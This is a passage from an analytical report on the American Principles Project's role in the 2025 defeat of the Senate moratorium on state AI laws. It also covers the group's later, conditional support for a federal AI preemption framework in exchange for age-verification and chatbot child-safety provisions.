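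The four or five Republicans who were openly against the moratorium are a better guide to how much opposition there was before the vote than the 99 senators who voted to remove it. PYMNTS reported that Thune had predicted in June that some version would stay in the bill. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, saw a moratorium as a way to force Congress to write rules, and apparently wanted one that lasted only until the end of Trump's term. Blackburn herself had been ready to accept five years. The vote shows that very few senators would defend this text at four in the morning after the deal had collapsed.

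This also changes what an organization can claim credit for, because it needed only to help secure the first four Republicans rather than persuade 52. Blackburn was the one who moved at the end.

### Who changed Blackburn's mind?

Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the reversal was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, also said events had gone more or less as the two men described. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, a report on AI skepticism in Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, Woolf wrote that the deal floundered after "Bannon and others" contacted Blackburn's office in outrage.

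The timing is consistent with Bannon having influenced Blackburn. He announced her decision two hours before she did, which shows that he had access but not that he changed her mind. Much of the detail comes from Bannon and Davis themselves, who were celebrating their victory, and Blackburn's spokesperson later disputed that Bannon had talked her out of the deal. Davis's figures for the telephone campaign are also less impressive than his description of it. He said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, an average of 90 contacts per senator.

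Cobun Zweifel-Keegan gave a different explanation in an opinion piece for IAPP. He wrote that the letter from the 130 organizations had apparently prompted Blackburn's reversal by showing her what the "burden" clause would do to child-safety laws. Cruz refused to remove the clause, and she withdrew her support. This explanation ties her reversal to the moratorium's text and fits her long record of putting children's online safety ahead of other technology legislation, but Zweifel-Keegan offered no direct evidence that the letter had changed her mind.

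Both accounts could be right. She would have learned from the letter that the deal didn't protect the laws she cared about, and from Bannon's call that she could drop it without losing support on the right. Her statement mentioned children and artists, whom the coalition had written about, and conservatives, whose treatment Davis had been complaining about. But all three were already priorities of hers, so the wording doesn't show who persuaded her.

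Other explanations address why other senators joined Blackburn. Thierer, who had proposed a moratorium in 2024, blamed Republican "animus surrounding Big Tech" in comments reproduced in the R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*. Axios (2025) reported on the day of the vote that Republican opponents valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the risk to broadband grants. The Tech Oversight Project's *Trump 💘 Big Tech, 📈 Big Tech’s Lobbying Blitz* credited parents who had lost children and then lobbied for state laws, some of which bear the children's names. These pressures built up over weeks, and without them Blackburn's change of mind might have produced only a tie.

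### How much of this was APP?

Very little of the 99–1 vote can be traced to APP. Nguyen and Woolf do not mention the group in their accounts of the defeat. Axios did not mention it when it mapped the two sides on 24 June, and on 27 June The Texas Tribune did not include it among the outside groups lobbying senators. The Tribune named Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was lobbying members of Congress, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which was preparing advertisements for conservative viewers of Fox News streaming and Newsmax. A small group can call Senate offices without reporters finding out. But these writers were looking for conservative opponents, and APP is a well-known conservative group.

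Lobbying records would be better evidence, because organizations that lobby Congress must report the issues they raise. ProPublica's collection shows that between 2020 and early 2024 APP's own lobbyists worked on Section 230, several antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms, a bill to open up app stores and the bill to force the sale of TikTok. None of the reports lists a bill about AI. But the collection ends in the first quarter of 2024, more than a year before the moratorium, so it shows that APP was able to lobby on the issue but not whether it did.

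In APP's later account, Schweppe called Blackburn a key figure in thwarting the moratorium but claimed no part in it for APP. The omission is fairly telling from a group that credits itself with Trump's victory in the battleground states, although Schweppe had been at the FTC at the time and was writing mainly to promote a new bill. Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the failure of his deal, which could mean dozens of organizations.

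APP may have helped indirectly. Its years of campaigning for age verification and against the large technology companies helped make Republicans suspicious of the moratorium. Republican states had also passed the kind of laws it wanted, which gave governors and state legislators laws of their own to protect. But many other groups had campaigned for the same things. APP can reasonably be called part of the movement that defeated the moratorium, but there is no evidence that it changed a senator's vote, and the result would probably have been the same without it.

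## What did the group do when federal preemption came back?

### The defense bill and the executive order

Preemption was back within five months of the Senate vote. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported that Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, were offering colleagues language for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) that would override state AI laws. Members often attach unrelated measures to this defense bill because Congress passes one every year. The White House supported the attempt, but Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it had "lost its momentum".

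Scalise announced in the first week of December 2025 that preemption would stay out of the bill. More than 290 state lawmakers had written to Congress to oppose it, MacKenzie reported in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was campaigning against the measure. Some Republicans who had opposed preemption that summer had become quieter. Governor Sanders had led the governors' letter in June, but when Adams asked her office about the new attempt, it praised Trump's leadership on AI and did not mention states' rights.

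APP does not appear to have commented publicly on the NDAA attempt. It also did not sign a 5 December letter to Trump in which the Institute for Family Studies and 21 other groups said they had spent six months organizing against the moratorium and then against preemption in the NDAA.

The letter was meant to stop an executive order that the White House was preparing as another way to restrain the states. An executive order can direct federal agencies to act against a state law, though it cannot repeal one. Under a draft that leaked on 19 November, the Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department would help choose which laws to challenge, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The order would also direct the FTC to write a policy statement supporting preemption. Schweppe was still working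 at the FTC, but nothing shows that he worked on it.

Trump signed the order on 11 December, and APP does not appear to have taken a public position on it. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, told their law firm's clients that state AI laws on children would survive, which may have reassured groups such as APP. Some conservatives remained uneasy. Jipping and Malcolm (2025), in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, hoped that the details would respect federalism, the constitutional division of power between Washington and the states.

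The Center for American Principles, a separate organization from APP despite the similar name, joined Americans for Prosperity that winter in asking Congress for a national approach to AI by signing the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026).

### What the federal framework offered

Trump had also told two advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to recommend legislation that would preempt state AI laws. The White House published the resulting *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 20 March. The moratorium had contained only preemption, but the framework outlines seven objectives for Congress, starting with protecting children and ending with preempting "cumbersome" state AI laws.

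The federal framework would leave states their traditional power to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *White House Releases National Legislative Policy Framework for AI*. The framework also asks Congress not to preempt generally applicable state laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material.

A state law that makes every pornography site check ages would probably survive as "generally applicable" because it applies whether or not the site uses AI. So would the app-store laws in Utah and Texas, which were at greater risk under the moratorium. A state law written specifically for AI chatbots would have much less protection. The White House had already tried to stop such bills in Utah and Florida, according to The Daily Signal's *Pro Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats*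 (2026).

The White House asked Congress to set "commercially reasonable, privacy protective" requirements for age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use. It called these checks "age assurance" and gave as an example "parental attestation", in which a parent vouches for a child's age. Mark Smith of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, explained at an FTC (2026) workshop in January that age assurance includes everything from typing in a birthday to scanning a passport, while "age verification" usually means the stricter methods. The child-protection section did not cover pornography sites or app stores, the subjects of the two bills that APP cared about most.

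### Schweppe's terms

Schweppe had returned to APP by then. In *Congress Should Pass a Federal Age Verification Law This Year*, dated 4 March, Schweppe (2026) named the SCREEN Act, which covers pornography sites, and the App Store Accountability Act as top priorities for the group. Schweppe presented both bills as following the states' example, since 25 states had passed a law on pornography sites and four had passed one on app stores.

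Schweppe responded to the federal framework within days, in an essay that APP republished from his newsletter. He called the argument for the moratorium "fairly sound" and repeated its supporters' points about China, California and the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules. But he objected that those supporters had ignored the public, which wanted some regulation of AI, especially to protect children. He thought the White House had now fixed this with "one big, beautiful federal standard".

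His support had conditions. He wrote that the package would "continue to earn support" from groups like APP as long as it included provisions similar to three things:

- age verification for pornography sites, as in the SCREEN Act
- age verification for app stores, as in the App Store Accountability Act
- some protection for children, and some power for parents, over AI chatbots

His first two conditions were the passage of bills that the House Energy and Commerce Committee had recently approved. The third is vague enough that almost any chatbot provision could meet it.

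Schweppe was more confident about the text than its wording justified. He described the age-assurance clause as "in other words, a federal age verification law", though a parent's word could satisfy it. He also announced that age verification was "in", partly because Sacks and Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-industry group Build American AI, had reposted his tweet saying so. Those reposts did not commit anyone to the clause, and Schweppe conceded that the substance was still under negotiation.

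Leamer later confirmed that a deal was possible. He told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, that including child protections was the only way to win the child-safety coalition's support for preemption, and called it "smart politics". Schweppe concluded much the same, saying "We just have to make deals." But Schweppe gave up some of his bargaining power by offering his support on the day the White House published its outline, before Congress had agreed to any of his terms.

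### The two polls

Schweppe used one poll to explain what was wrong with the moratorium and another to show that his conditions were popular. He did not mention that both came from organizations with a stake in the results.

The polling firm OnMessage conducted the first poll on 5–9 March 2026. Schweppe reported that 81 percent of likely voters supported government guardrails on AI, while 10 percent wanted companies to innovate without restrictions. The results appeared in *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), which announced the launch of the advocacy group Alliance for Better Future. APP has a seat on the group's policy council, alongside the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and others. The announcement does not identify who paid for the poll.

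The alliance summarized the question as a choice between "safeguards to protect consumers and children" and operating "without restrictions", and few people would choose the second. In another question, voters chose between a candidate who wanted safeguards and one who said that restrictions would let China get ahead, and they preferred the first by 77 percent to 13. These answers are good evidence that the public wants rules, but they do not show whether people want Congress or their state to make them.

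For the second poll, Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, surveyed 1,048 likely voters on 24–26 February. The poll found 81 percent support for requiring pornography sites to verify ages and 83 percent for requiring app stores to do so. American Principles Project's *Don't Fall for Big Tech's Latest Fake Talking Point About "Digital ID"* calls it "an APP and Cygnal poll", which suggests APP paid for at least some of it, though the fact sheet does not identify its funders.

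In his essay on the framework, Schweppe presented these as the shares of voters who "support the SCREEN Act" and "support the App Store Accountability Act". The questions each described a federal law in a sentence, without naming either bill. They included the law's purpose, such as stopping minors from downloading apps without a parent's consent, but not the loss of privacy for adults. Support might be lower among people who had heard both sides.

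The broad result is still believable, because APP's fact sheet also cites an April 2025 YouGov poll in which 80 percent of adults thought states should be able to require age checks on sexual websites. But that question was about the power of states. In the results APP published, neither YouGov nor Cygnal asked whether people would give up other state AI laws in exchange for federal age verification, the trade Schweppe was proposing.

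### A reversal, or the same priority?

This could easily be called a reversal. APP had opposed a measure to override state AI laws, and nine months later its senior adviser was backing a plan to override them. He even accepted most of the argument for the original measure. APP, which began by fighting the Common Core as federal interference in state policy, was now asking Washington for a single standard. In June 2026, American Principles Project's *Coalition Demands Federal Action on Pornography* (2026) used the moratorium supporters' favorite word, "patchwork", when it argued for a federal solution "rather than relying solely on a patchwork of state laws".

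But APP had wanted federal age-verification laws all along. The 2025 moratorium threatened some of the state laws it liked and gave it nothing in return. The 2026 federal framework would probably leave those laws in place, and it gave APP a chance to extend them to the whole country. A group that cared mainly about age verification could oppose the moratorium and support the framework without changing its mind about anything important. In his July 2025 essay, Schilling proposed only federal remedies for the AI problems he described, which also fits this explanation.

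Schweppe's position does not fit the states' rights argument that other conservatives had made against the moratorium. On that argument, states should be free to regulate AI because they act sooner than Congress and can learn from one another, so a federal standard that overrides them is objectionable even if its first version is good. If Congress did not foresee the next danger to children, states would have to wait for it to act again. With chatbots, for example, Utah and Florida were considering laws while Congress was still debating its own. Schweppe did not mention the White House's opposition to those state bills. He also did not ask that states keep the power to go further than federal law, and he counted California's use of its power as a reason for preemption.

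The better explanation is therefore that APP's priority stayed the same and never depended on state authority. States were useful to the group when only they were passing age-verification laws. This conclusion is tentative because little is known about how much weight APP gave to states' rights in 2025.

### What the other opponents wanted in return

Like APP, other opponents of the moratorium came to support a national law. Shortly before the White House published its outline, Blackburn released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she promoted as "one federal rulebook". Davis, who had helped defeat the five-year deal, said that the Article III Project "proudly supports" it. The Institute for Family Studies called it an excellent vehicle for the president's plan in *Four 'C'heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Cochrane, who had argued for state experiments in 2025 while at Heritage,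 co-wrote that essay.

These allies wanted more than APP did. Blackburn's 17-title draft would end Section 230 after two years, impose a duty on platforms to limit designs that harm minors, and require outside audits of AI systems for political bias. It would also let private parties and state attorneys general sue over dangerous AI products. The White House had warned Congress against "open-ended liability". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that banning state laws while discouraging new liability meant "open season on the American public", as MacKenzie reported in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. Schweppe wrote that someone might quibble with the language on children but he would not.

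APP does not appear to have endorsed Blackburn's bill. Schweppe admired her tactics. He thought she was using the bill to get her own provisions, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, into the final package, and was not really trying to pass it. Davis treated it as a bill that Congress should pass "without delay".

The Institute for Family Studies also had difficulty supporting a national rulebook after defending state laws, though it had been clearer than APP about the role of states. Its December letter asked for a federal standard that "does not tie the hands of states from legislating on future threats". Blackburn's draft partly met that request, because the Kids Online Safety Act would let states go beyond the federal rules on children, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. When the institute praised the draft, it cited its finding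 that voters opposed preemption by 3 to 1 but did not discuss how much state law the bill would displace.

### The bills after March 2026

On 30 April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would meet Schweppe's condition on chatbots, the GUARD Act, sponsored by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would require age checks, ban AI companions for minors, and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. It would also make it a crime to knowingly build chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors, according to the Institute for Family Studies' account of the same language in Blackburn's draft. APP urged the full Senate to pass the bill and the House to take up a companion bill. Schilling's endorsement did not ask for preemption of state laws in return, so APP was also willing to take the child-safety provisions it wanted one at a time.

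On 4 June, Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft is much narrower than the moratorium. It would probably not block laws on app stores and pornography sites, which do not target the development of models, but it might block Texas's ban on developing AI systems that produce child pornography.

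APP has no known position on the draft, which seems to fall short of Schweppe's conditions. Fairplay's *Statement* (2026), from a child-safety group, complained that the draft did nothing about several harms that chatbots had already caused. APP's press releases that month were about other bills. On 10 June, with the House reportedly moving toward votes on online child safety, American Principles Project's *Child Safety, Age Verification Take Center Stage in House* (2026) asked leaders to put the SCREEN Act and the App Store Accountability Act first. Five days later, APP sent senators a letter from more than two dozen conservative leaders and groups supporting the SAFE for Kids Act, another age-verification bill for pornography sites. Schilling said the bill put the burden on the websites, "not on overwhelmed parents". The White House has suggested parental attestation, which would put at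 least some of the burden on parents.

These are APP's last known statements on the bills, so its position in December 2026 can only be inferred from them. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that Congress was still considering dozens of AI bills in September. It is unclear what happened to each of APP's bills after the summer. Preemption was still in dispute at the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at it since the previous December.
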